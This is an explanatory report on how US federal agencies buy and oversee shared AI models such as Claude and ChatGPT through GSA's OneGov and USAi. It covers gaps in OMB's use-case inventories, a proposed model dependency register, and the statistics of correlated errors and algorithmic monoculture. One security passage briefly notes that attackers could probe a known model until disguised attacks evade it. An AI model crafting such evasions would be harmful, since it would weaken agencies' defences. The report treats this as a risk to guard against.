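# What goes wrong in oversight when many government agencies use one AI model

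## How one AI model comes to serve many agencies

A general-purpose AI model, usually a large language model, can be used for many tasks its developer did not specifically build it for, such as summarizing case files, drafting letters or writing software. Governments increasingly buy access to such models through a central buyer, a body that negotiates terms once for the whole government with the vendor (the company that develops or supplies the model). Each ordering agency then obtains the model under those terms. The agencies remain legally separate. When one of them wrongly denies somebody a benefit, it answers for the mistake to its own head and auditors, the legislature and the courts, even if a dozen other agencies rely on the same model.

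The main example here is the US federal government, whose central buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA's acting acquisition chief traced the current consolidation of purchasing to the Hoover Commission, the postwar review of the executive branch that laid out the agency's mission 77 years earlier (Wakeman, 2026, *GSA’s centralization push is a return to its roots*). AI is a recent addition to the catalogue, and its official name has already changed. An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is why the government's current price list, published by GSA, is titled *Buy SI*. Some agencies were still using the old term in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged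 for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

### Routes from the vendor to an agency's staff

The basic mechanism is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts whose terms GSA has already negotiated. An agency's contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign, change and enforce government contracts, orders from it and skips most of the bargaining. Without the Schedule, agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule on August 5, 2025.

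Under the OneGov strategy, GSA also negotiates temporary discounts with manufacturers on behalf of the whole government. Agencies can then order at the discounted price, usually through the Schedule. GSA's *OneGov IT* listed 23 such offers in August 2026, most of them for ordinary software such as electronic signatures and data backup.

An agency that takes up an offer often buys from a reseller rather than from the model's developer. GSA directs federal buyers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to a reseller in its price list, although the newest OpenAI agreement also permits direct orders. GSA describes the use of resellers for early offers as an intentional transition, and plans to move more agreements to direct contracts with manufacturers to make clear who is accountable under the contract. For now, three firms (developer, cloud host and reseller) may stand between the model and the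 civil servant, and who enforces OneGov's terms against them is in dispute.

Agencies can also get AI models through cloud services. AI companies partnered with Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services to reach federal customers before finishing the government's security review for cloud products, the trade outlet FedScoop reported in 2025. An agency with a cloud contract may therefore be able to use a model without a new purchase. GSA advises buyers that they might already have AI through existing tools or government cloud platforms.

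GSA also runs its own shared service, USAi, which grew out of GSAi, a chatbot for GSA staff. USAi opened to other agencies in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Staff can use a chat window, and an agency's programmers can connect their own applications to the models through an application programming interface (API). In FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025), Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer at the launch, told agencies that they would not have full control over the service or complete freedom in choosing models, and that a general-purpose platform would not suit many niche uses. He also expected the market to replace it eventually.

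The last route is the hardest to see from outside. A software company builds a model into a product that the agency already owns or buys for other reasons, such as a word processor or help-desk system. OneGov's catalogue has many products with built-in AI, including Microsoft's Copilot, Adobe's document tools and ServiceNow's workflow software. Perplexity's research assistant draws on several leading models, so an agency that orders Perplexity may be using the same model that another agency orders by name.

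These routes overlap. One department could have lawyers using ChatGPT under OneGov, a pilot team using an OpenAI model through USAi, programmers calling it from a Microsoft cloud account, and everyone else using it in office software. Each route may have its own contract, bill and administrator. Some agencies also buy outside the central offers. The Department of Health and Human Services, for instance, made a sole-source award to Anthropic.

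### Prices and the number of people covered

OpenAI charged each agency $1 for the first year of ChatGPT Enterprise, and the other vendors followed with similarly small charges. In September 2026, the largest offers began to change to usage-based pricing, in which an agency pays for each token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) that the model reads or writes. The table shows GSA's list as of November 25, 2026.

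| Product | First price | Price in late November 2026 | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Anthropic Claude | $1 per user | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Google Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| xAI Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
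| USAi | free | platform fee plus usage costs | none listed |

USAi's pricing changed first. At the start of September, GSA updated its website to show that USAi was no longer free for federal agencies, but it did not answer questions about the size of the fee (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). On September 10, GSA announced the OpenAI agreement, a 27-month offer starting October 1 with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived a monthly license fee of $15 per user (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic's agreement followed on October 27, also with no minimum purchase, in the same year as a government order to stop using Claude. Google has so far kept its old price by twice extending its offer for short periods, and the offer now ends on February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026,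 *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

An agency that moves from a flat price to usage-based pricing starts paying more when its staff use the tools more. Gartner analysts cited in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) consider usage-based costs hard to predict because vendors disclose little about how they calculate token consumption. A Forrester analyst warned that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. Agencies face these prices after their staff have spent a year building habits around the tools.

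GSA estimated in September 2026 that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion in total. About $1.4 billion of that came from AI agreements that expanded access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which is about $400 per employee. GSA did not say in its announcement how it calculated the savings, but the figure must depend heavily on what it assumes agencies would otherwise have paid. If an agency pays $1 for a product it would never have bought at list price, it saves much less than the discount.

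Access is also different from use. OpenAI counted over a million government employees with access to ChatGPT before the new agreement, which opens the offer to about 23 million people across federal, state, local and tribal government. Figures for use are less complete. At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, more than 70 percent of staff use large language models and have four AI tools to choose from, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*. The agency is fairly small and office-based, so its rate of use may not be typical of the government as a whole.

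### The rules each agency must follow

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and management, set the main rules in two memoranda issued on April 3, 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it. Neither covers AI that is part of a national security system.

OMB's memorandum on how agencies use AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires each agency head to name a chief AI officer. That officer maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses, advises the agency head, and sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact. Larger agencies must also publish an AI strategy. Much of the memorandum is about speeding up the use of AI. OMB wants agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements and reuse one another's code, models and assessments.

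The strictest duties apply to high-impact uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. The label applies to each use rather than to the model. Using a chatbot to tidy up meeting notes is not high-impact, but using the same chatbot to summarize a medical file could be if a benefits examiner relies on the summary to reject a claim. A footnote in M-25-22 restates the test as "the primary basis", which is arguably narrower, since a decision can have several principal bases but hardly more than one primary one. An agency inclined to read the rule narrowly could cite that footnote.

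For high-impact uses, agencies must follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. If a use falls short, the agency must have a plan to suspend it until it complies, and must stop using the AI if it cannot properly reduce the risk. Agencies can waive requirements if they can justify doing so, according to the National Law Review's summary of the two memoranda.

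*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by OMB's director (Vought, 2025), sets the purchasing rules for contracts from solicitations issued from about the end of September 2025, and for renewals after that date. Before buying, an agency must assemble a team from across its offices, identify reasonably foreseeable uses and judge, as far as practicable, whether any is likely to be high-impact. It must also test, as far as practicable, what vendors propose. Its contracts must let it monitor and evaluate the system regularly, protect it from being locked in to one vendor, and bar the vendor from training commercial models on its non-public data without consent.

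The purchasing rules exempt common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Vought's example is a word processor that uses AI to suggest text or correct spelling, as opposed to one bought mainly for its AI. M-25-21, which covers agencies' use of AI, applies to any "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI". An agency's use of a model built into office software can therefore be subject to the rules on use even though the purchasing rules didn't apply, and the checks normally made at purchase may never have happened.

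M-25-22 also requires an authorization to operate before an agency deploys an AI system. To grant one, a senior official formally decides that the system may run and accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. Each agency must make this decision itself, but it can get much of the evidence from others. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services centrally, and GSA encourages agencies to build on authorizations that others have granted. The decision is mainly about security, so an official can properly authorize a model that keeps data safe but interprets pension rules poorly.

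### One agency's accountability line

An accountability line is the chain of officials, auditors, legislators and courts that one agency answers to. GSA is a convenient example because it has published its internal arrangements, though it is unusual because it both uses these models and is the central buyer.

The Administrator, as head of GSA, is responsible for its use of AI and may delegate the acceptance of risk. The chief AI officer ranks below the Administrator. Whitman (2025) describes the review process in *AI strategies and compliance plan*. An oversight committee drawn from several offices reviews every request to use AI. If the use is high-impact, the team behind it must submit an impact statement, an independent evaluation plan and results from real-world tests. A governance board co-chaired by the Deputy Administrator then decides whether to approve the use. Approved systems are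 monitored continuously and must be registered again each year. High-impact uses include the face-matching software that checks people's identity on Login.gov, the government's sign-in service.

The chief AI officer has a somewhat awkward position in this chain, because the officer is meant both to promote adoption and to make sure that somebody independent reviews the riskiest uses. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the White House presented these officials in 2025 as "change agents and AI advocates". Combining these duties may work well where the officer has strong colleagues in privacy and security, and less well where the officer is most of the AI staff.

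Four further checks operate outside management. GSA's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, audits its programs and reports to both the Administrator and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can audit any agency on behalf of Congress. Congress controls agencies' funding, and its committees can call officials to testify. Courts hear cases brought by people harmed by an agency's decision, often under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. The agency has to defend its reasons in court even if a vendor's model helped produce them.

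Most of this oversight applies only within one agency. If the Social Security Administration ordered the same model through the same OneGov offer, its own head, chief AI officer and inspector general would oversee its use, and GSA's governance board would have no say. GAO, OMB and Congress can look across agencies, but they depend a good deal on what each agency records and reports. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) sees a growing risk of fragmented governance, with uneven protection for the people AI affects most.

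### The case for sharing

The most obvious advantage of central purchasing is lower prices. Agencies used to pay different rates for identical products. GSA can bargain with more than $100 billion of annual federal technology spending behind it, and a small commission with a few hundred staff gets the same discount as a cabinet department.

The savings in time and expertise may matter more. M-25-22 expects a purchasing team to cover acquisition, cybersecurity, privacy, civil liberties, budgeting and law, which is a lot to ask of a small agency. USAi lets GSA do part of that work once. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, told a webinar that the alternative had been months of authorization followed by isolated pilots, with agencies solving the same problems "over and over and over again in different ways" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). USAi also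 has a console where agencies can run standard tests on several models side by side and export the results for an audit. Palmer was speaking for a service that had just begun to charge, so his account calls for some caution, but the duplication he described is a familiar problem in government technology.

Common terms also leave each agency with less to check, because every agreement sets the same expectations for support, patching and access controls. GSA has been trying to extend this approach through a standard AI contract clause, which vendors were still contesting in August 2026, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Agencies that buy centrally can still choose among models, since OneGov and USAi both offer competing products.

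OneGov is in some tension with OMB's own advice, however. Vought warns against costly dependence on a single vendor and suggests that agencies favor sellers who avoid bulk-pricing arrangements and exclusive discounts that concentrate spending, but OneGov is a bulk-pricing arrangement by design. The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements reduce the conflict because they have no minimum orders, so an agency can leave without a penalty, though leaving may still be disruptive.

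The United Kingdom and Australia have comparable arrangements. British departments have long bought cloud services, including AI, through G-Cloud, a central catalogue with pre-agreed terms. In 2025 the government signed non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A central team has also built Humphrey, a shared set of AI tools for civil servants. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency negotiates whole-of-government agreements with large suppliers, and it coordinated a trial of Microsoft's Copilot across dozens of agencies in the first half of 2024. The Department of Finance hosts GovAI, a shared platform. Responsibility is as divided as it is in Washington. Each British department has an accounting officer who answers to Parliament for its spending, and Australian law places a similar duty on the "accountable authority" of each public body.

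Overseeing a shared model involves finding out where agencies use it, estimating and testing for the errors agencies have in common, and deciding who is responsible when it is wrong. It also involves writing the contract, managing updates, securing the right and the means to audit, and planning for the model's withdrawal or failure.

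## Finding out where the model is used

When a shared model turns out to have a fault, somebody has to warn the agencies that rely on it, and that requires a list of how they use it. Most other oversight needs the same list. An inspector general can't test a use that nobody has recorded, and OMB can't judge how much of the government depends on one model without counting the functions that use it.

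A government can buy a model and still lack a list of where it is used, because purchase records show who paid for access and very little about how the model was used afterward. An agency that orders ten thousand chatbot licenses has one order on file, whether its staff use the chatbot to polish emails or to summarize disability claims. If the model is built into another company's product, the invoice has that company's name on it. GSA could count every OneGov order for Claude and still not know how many agencies depend on Claude, or for what.

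### The federal inventories

The closest thing the US government has to a list of where a model is used is the AI use case inventory, which agencies must compile every year under a federal statute and a 2020 executive order. Each entry is a use case, meaning a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to do its work, so hundreds of entries can involve the same model.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the current rules. Every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community files its entries with OMB, then posts a public version on its own website. For the 2025 inventories, the entries were due on December 22, 2025 and the public versions on January 28, 2026. Agencies must list uses at every stage from development to retirement, including AI embedded in other systems and AI that a third party bought or built for them.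 When unsure, they should include the use.

In each entry, the agency describes the problem it wants to solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. It also gives a contact address, the stage of development and the vendor's name, if there is one, and answers questions about personal data and security authorization. For deployed high-impact uses, it answers nine more questions about topics such as testing, independent review and appeals. The form has no field for the model or its version. FedScoop reported that OMB also dropped a question about the contract's identification number when it added the one about the vendor's name. An auditor could have used that number to find the contract behind an entry, which is harder with only the vendor's name.

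Agencies don't have to list AI that is part of a national security system. They can also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or the AI already influences decisions about individuals. They may withhold entries or details from the public version of the list where the law allows, but OMB forbids them to do so just to avoid embarrassment.

The more important gap for general-purpose models is that agencies may report 20 common kinds of use together, because OMB considers it "impracticable" to demand a separate entry for every use of commercial software. These include drafting documents, summarizing reports, writing code, searching agency information and managing cybersecurity, which make up much of what people do with a large language model. Only high-impact uses still need their own entries.

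A pooled list can give very little detail. In its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that hears disputes over workplace safety citations, reported AI in its word processors. It named the product as "Microsoft 365 apps" and gave the number of users as 1 to 100. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists "M365 Copilot" for sorting email and writing first drafts. Neither list has a column for the model inside the product.

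The 2025 inventories are the newest full set, and OMB does not appear to have issued later instructions requiring agencies to name the model and version. OMB's combined file, last updated in April 2026, has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Microsoft's Copilot accounts for 102 of them, and agencies named Claude 25 times.

Even the growth in the total is uncertain. Government Executive calculated a 105 percent increase over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130 instead of 1,757. Part of the increase came from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman attributed this mainly to newly included research projects and said actual use had not changed much, according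 to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Brookings found that most 2025 entries lack any details of how the system was developed, and that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses are missing some of the required information about risk. Agencies also interpret the high-impact label differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact if the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection applied the label to its uses even while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. Two agencies could therefore use the same model in much the same way, but only one would have to answer the questions about risk.

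GAO found similar problems in an earlier report on the inventories of 23 civilian agencies, and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. The Small Business Administration posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. Its inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans, as Bracken (2026) reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but the agency's managers disagreed, even though the system could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

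### Searching the inventories for Claude

The inventories had an unplanned test in early 2026, when the White House ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and people wanted to know which agencies used Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* gave a partial answer on the day of the order, drawing on press coverage, company announcements and one agency's inventory. It listed the Department of Health and Human Services, the Office of Personnel Management, two Energy Department laboratories and NASA, where Claude had helped plan a drive by a Mars rover.

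FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* followed with a more systematic search of 20 agencies' 2025 disclosures and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic's tools. Some entries were quite specific. NASA listed a pilot chatbot for staff at the Goddard Space Flight Center and another planned for Langley Research Center, both using Claude Sonnet 3.5. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to use Claude to automate analytical reports and data visualizations.

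FedScoop judged the result "almost certainly an undercount", and the Treasury Department is the clearest example. A spokesman told FedScoop that roughly 100 Treasury engineers had been using Anthropic products to write code, yet Treasury's disclosure did not mention Claude. The department had reported 129 uses of AI that year, 61 of them at the Internal Revenue Service, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. The *Treasury Compliance Plan* describes the department's inventory as "comprehensive and regularly audited". Treasury may not have broken any rule, because writing code is one of the 20 kinds of use that agencies can pool, and a department that pools them can follow OMB's instructions without listing each tool separately.

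At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the problem was the number of companies involved. Its Cybersecurity Operations Center used a product from the security firm Andesite AI to help review possible incidents and conduct investigations. The product ran on Claude Sonnet, which it accessed through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. FedScoop could trace this only because VA had described the whole chain in its entry. If VA had named only the vendor, a search for "Claude" or "Anthropic" would have missed it. Since cybersecurity is another of the pooled categories, VA might not have needed a separate entry.

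The count is too low for several other reasons. It leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research. Agencies differ in how much detail they give, and some entries name neither the model nor its maker. According to Brookings, the inventories do not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative launched in 2025. Some staff may not know which model a product uses, particularly if the supplier can switch models without telling them.

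Contractors' own use of AI is even harder to find. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) reports that GSA's March 2026 draft of a standard AI clause would have required contractors to identify the AI systems they used on a contract. The final version applies only when the government is buying AI and generally leaves out tools that contractors use internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). A consulting firm could use the same model to prepare studies for five agencies without any of them knowing.

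### A dependency register

A dependency register would fix much of this by recording what each agency's work relies on. It would have one row for each job an agency does, such as deciding which security alerts to investigate. Each row would name the model and its version, every company between the developer and the agency, and the official responsible for the model's use. It would also describe who would be affected by mistakes and what staff would do if the model became unavailable or unreliable.

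An overseer could search the register by model, which is its main difference from the inventories. Under GSA's new clause, a contractor has seven days to report certain harmful changes, such as a material loss of accuracy. An official who received such a report could filter the register for that model and version, get a list of functions and people to call, and start with the functions that affect many people and have no fallback. When the order on Anthropic came, the Department of Health and Human Services told its divisions to begin contingency planning by "understanding dependencies and identifying potential alternatives". With a register, the divisions would already have had much of that information.

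The table fills in one row for VA's cybersecurity use, as FedScoop described it, and compares each field with OMB's 2025 form.

| Field | VA's cybersecurity use | What OMB's form asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Reviewing possible security incidents and helping with investigations | Purpose and outputs |
| Model | Claude Sonnet | Nothing |
| Version | Blank in the reporting | Nothing |
| Route of supply | Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Andesite AI, VA | Vendor's name |
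| Responsible official | Blank in the reporting | A contact email, which the public version can replace with a general address |
| Fallback | Blank in the reporting | Whether a fail-safe exists, for deployed high-impact uses only |
| People affected | Blank in the reporting | Potential impacts, for deployed high-impact uses only |

Four of the seven fields are blank, although this was one of the better-documented uses. "Sonnet" names a line of models with several versions, so an overseer who learned of a fault in one version could not tell whether VA used that version. NASA gave a version for its chatbots, which suggests that agencies can supply this information. VA did not respond when FedScoop asked about its plans for phasing out Claude, so whether it had a fallback is unknown.

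### Effort, age and security

Agencies already leave much of the existing form blank, and a longer form could produce more blanks. The burden would be heaviest for small agencies, which may have nobody working on AI full time. But suppliers are better placed to know the model, version and route of supply, and the government could ask them once per product instead of asking every agency. Microsoft, for example, could tell GSA which models are in Copilot, and GSA could fill in those fields for every agency that uses it.

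Contractors already have to gather some of this information. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA's final clause requires contractors to pass its terms on to certain subcontractors that work on a model processing government data. Contractors must also use subcontractors' attestations to demonstrate compliance. Passing on the model's name and version would add little to that work.

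The agency would still have to describe the function, the fallback and the people affected, which takes more thought. It could reserve full rows for high-impact uses and for work that would stop without the model. The 2025 inventories contain 445 high-impact uses, but that label is unreliable, so the agency also needs to check which work would stop. Agencies determined that another 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Everything else could stay in the pooled list, with a column added for the model. OMB is probably right that listing every instance of commercial AI is impracticable, but adding a column to a list that agencies already compile is a much smaller request.

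A register would also go out of date. The Environmental Protection Agency released its 2025 inventory in February 2026 and posted newer files in April and May (*Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, 2026). The National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group, complained in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that a GAO report on the Internal Revenue Service had to rely on an inventory from the previous June. The group suggested republishing the inventory at regular intervals, or after every update with a visible history of edits.

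Annual updates would probably be enough for functions and fallbacks, which change slowly. Versions can change within months, so they need a different method. Where an agency's software calls a model through an API, the request usually includes the model's name, which a program could copy into the register. For chat products and embedded AI, the agency would depend on notices from the supplier. Some rows would always be out of date, but an overseer could at least use them to find out which office to ask.

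The security objection is harder to answer. An attacker who knew which model sorted an agency's security alerts could test disguised attacks on the same model until one got past it. A list of functions without a fallback would also show where an outage would do the most damage. GSA's clause accounts for a similar risk. Its "government usage context" category covers records of AI use that could reveal the government's nonpublic activities or methods, including records that do so only when combined.

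OMB's existing arrangement partly solves this, because agencies send it a full inventory and can remove sensitive details before publishing. A register could work the same way. OMB, GAO and the inspectors general would see every field, while the public copy would leave out model versions and fallbacks, as well as the model's name for security work. The public copy should name the model for most other uses, because outsiders could look for Claude only where agencies had published its name. A complete register in one place would still attract attackers more than dozens of separate spreadsheets, so OMB might do better to leave the most sensitive rows with the agencies and record only that they exist.

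## Calculating what happens when agencies share the same errors

An overseer with a complete register would know which agencies use the same model, but would still have to work out how much harm a fault in it could do. That harm depends largely on whether the agencies make mistakes about the same people. Errors are correlated when they fall on the same cases more often than they would if each agency erred independently. Most of the theory comes from research on hiring, where scholars worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones.

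### Three agencies and a million people

Suppose a million people each apply for a different benefit from each of three agencies, and everyone qualifies for all three. Each agency wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, or 50,000 people. If the agencies err independently, the chance that all three refuse a given person is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 125 people in a million. If they always make the same mistakes, all three refuse the same 50,000 people.

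Agencies that share a model would probably fall somewhere in between, because their staff, records and instructions differ. To represent this, imagine a die with twenty sides, one of which means a wrongful refusal. For each person, there is a probability c that the three agencies share one roll of the die. Otherwise, each agency rolls its own. If p is the error rate (here 5 percent), the chance that all three are wrong is p when they share a roll and p³ when they don't. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

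P(all three wrong) = cp + (1 − c)p³

At c = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.000125, or about 25,063 people in a million.

In this example, c is also the correlation between any two agencies' errors. Two agencies both err with probability cp + (1 − c)p². This exceeds p², the probability if their errors were independent, by c × p(1 − p). The largest possible excess is p(1 − p), which occurs when their errors are identical, so c is the actual excess as a fraction of the maximum.

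| | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| People with one or two refusals | 142,500 | 71,250 | 0 |
| People with three refusals | 125 | 25,063 | 50,000 |
| People with at least one refusal | 142,625 | 96,313 | 50,000 |

The total stays the same because each agency still refuses 50,000 people, but sharing one model concentrates the refusals on fewer of them. An applicant's chance of at least one wrongful refusal falls from about 14 percent to 5 percent, while the chance of being refused all three benefits rises from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 20. When every organization a person applies to refuses them, this is called systemic rejection.

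Shared errors cause the same total harm as independent ones if losing two benefits is twice as bad as losing one, and losing three is three times as bad. They cause more harm if losing all three is more than three times as bad. That seems likely for people with few other resources, since somebody who loses one benefit may be able to get by on the other two.

A shared model might also be more accurate. Suppose it errs in 4 percent of cases instead of 5, and all three agencies repeat its errors exactly. Wrongful refusals fall to 120,000, but 40,000 people lose all three benefits. On the same assumptions about harm, this is worse than three independent agencies with a 5 percent error rate if losing all three benefits is more than about 3.75 times as bad as losing one. An agency's accuracy figures can't settle which arrangement is worse, because they include the number of wrongful refusals but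 not who received them.

But the independent case makes decisions by human officials look better than they were, because officials also make correlated errors through shared culture and common biases, as *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out. If the correlation among officials were already 0.2, all three agencies would refuse the same 10,100 people even without a shared model. Raising the correlation to 0.5 would then multiply systemic rejection by about 2.5, rather than 200.

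### Second opinions from the same model

Agencies catch many mistakes by having someone else review a case, such as a supervisor, an appeals officer or an auditor. Suppose the first agency in the example has wrongly refused someone and a second agency considers the same evidence. The chance that the second agency repeats the mistake is c + (1 − c)p, which is 5 percent if the errors are independent and 52.5 percent if c = 0.5. Of the first agency's 50,000 wrongful refusals, the second would let 2,500 stand if the errors are independent and 26,250 if c = 0.5.

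Correlation also makes the decisions look more reliable. Two agencies would agree about 90.5 percent of the time if their errors were independent and about 95 percent of the time at c = 0.5, although neither would be more accurate. An auditor who treats agreement as a sign of quality would have more confidence in the arrangement that catches fewer errors. Claimants also lose evidence, because fewer people refused by one agency have an approval from another to show the appeals officer. In the example, 142,500 people have such conflicting decisions when errors are independent, half as many at c = 0.5, and none at c = 1.

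Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agency averages the scores of n equally accurate reviewers, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is r. In statistics, the variance of an estimate is the average squared distance between it and its expected value, so a lower variance means less random error. Averaging n independent reviewers divides the variance by n. With correlated reviewers, the agency has to multiply that result by 1 + (n − 1)r, because the errors they have in common do not cancel out. The group is therefore worth this many independent reviewers:

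n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent reviewers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more never brings the total above two. Two people who read the original documents separately could therefore do better than ten who all start from the same model's summary.

The formula applies to averages of scores, but voting has a similar limit. At c = 0.5, half of the wrongful refusals come from a shared roll of the die, and every agency gets those cases wrong. About 25,000 people would still lose their benefits no matter how many agencies voted.

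### A more accurate algorithm can lower the quality of decisions

In the example, sharing changes who suffers the errors but not the total number of errors. Sharing can also make decisions worse on average, even when the shared algorithm is better than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen when two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate's true value is the same for both firms, but the firms see only imperfect rankings. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

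If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both use human evaluators, the evaluators may disagree about who is best, so the second firm can often hire its own evaluator's first choice. The first choice in a separate ranking tends to be better than the second choice in a ranking already used. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than a human evaluator, the benefit of a separate ranking can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy.

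Each firm still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up worse off than if they had kept their human evaluators. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey because each driver has a reason to use it.

The proof relies on two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about first place, the candidate that each ranks first must be better on average than the one it ranks second. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. Some, but not all, common statistical models of ranking meet both conditions. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn first. In this model, sharing has no effect and a firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get. A much more accurate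 algorithm also removes the problem, because its second choice is good enough.

The loss can be small. It was about 4 percent in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, which had three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates whose values ranged from 0 to 1, each firm got an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They could also construct cases in which the total value went from positive to negative, because their model allows an employee to cost more than they produce.

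In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved that the best achievable total value is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source of advice in its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the earlier paper.) The limit holds for any number of firms, provided that no candidate has a negative value and that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the advice is so biased that it often reverses the true order, the loss can be unlimited. They consider the result reassuring, although firms could still lose up to half the possible value in the worst case.

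Federal agencies resemble these firms when they recruit from the same applicants or choose among the same research proposals. Most decisions about benefits are different, because one agency's payment to a claimant doesn't prevent another from paying the same person. The paradox doesn't arise for these decisions. A more accurate shared model reduces the total number of errors, and the remaining concern is how those errors are distributed.

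### Measuring whether failures fall on the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of that distribution. They call the extent to which particular people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with outcome homogenization. Their measure is the fraction of people whom every decision-maker fails, divided by the fraction expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A result of 1 means that decision-makers all fail the same person as often as chance predicts. In the worked example, the measure is 1 at c = 0, 200.5 at c = 0.5 and 400 at c = 1.

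The measure suits government in some respects. It works even when agencies perform different tasks with different information, as long as somebody can classify each outcome as a failure or not. A version for people who deal with only some of the agencies compares each person's results with the failure rates of the ones they used.

A high ratio does not necessarily mean that many people are affected. If each agency in the example wrongly refused 10 percent of applicants instead of 5, complete sharing would leave 100,000 people with nothing, twice as many as before. But the ratio would fall from 400 to 100, because triple refusals would also be more common by chance. The ratio also becomes unstable when there are many agencies. If ten agencies each had a 5 percent error rate, a single person in the million whom all ten refused would produce a ratio of about ten million. An overseer should therefore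 report the number of people as well as the ratio.

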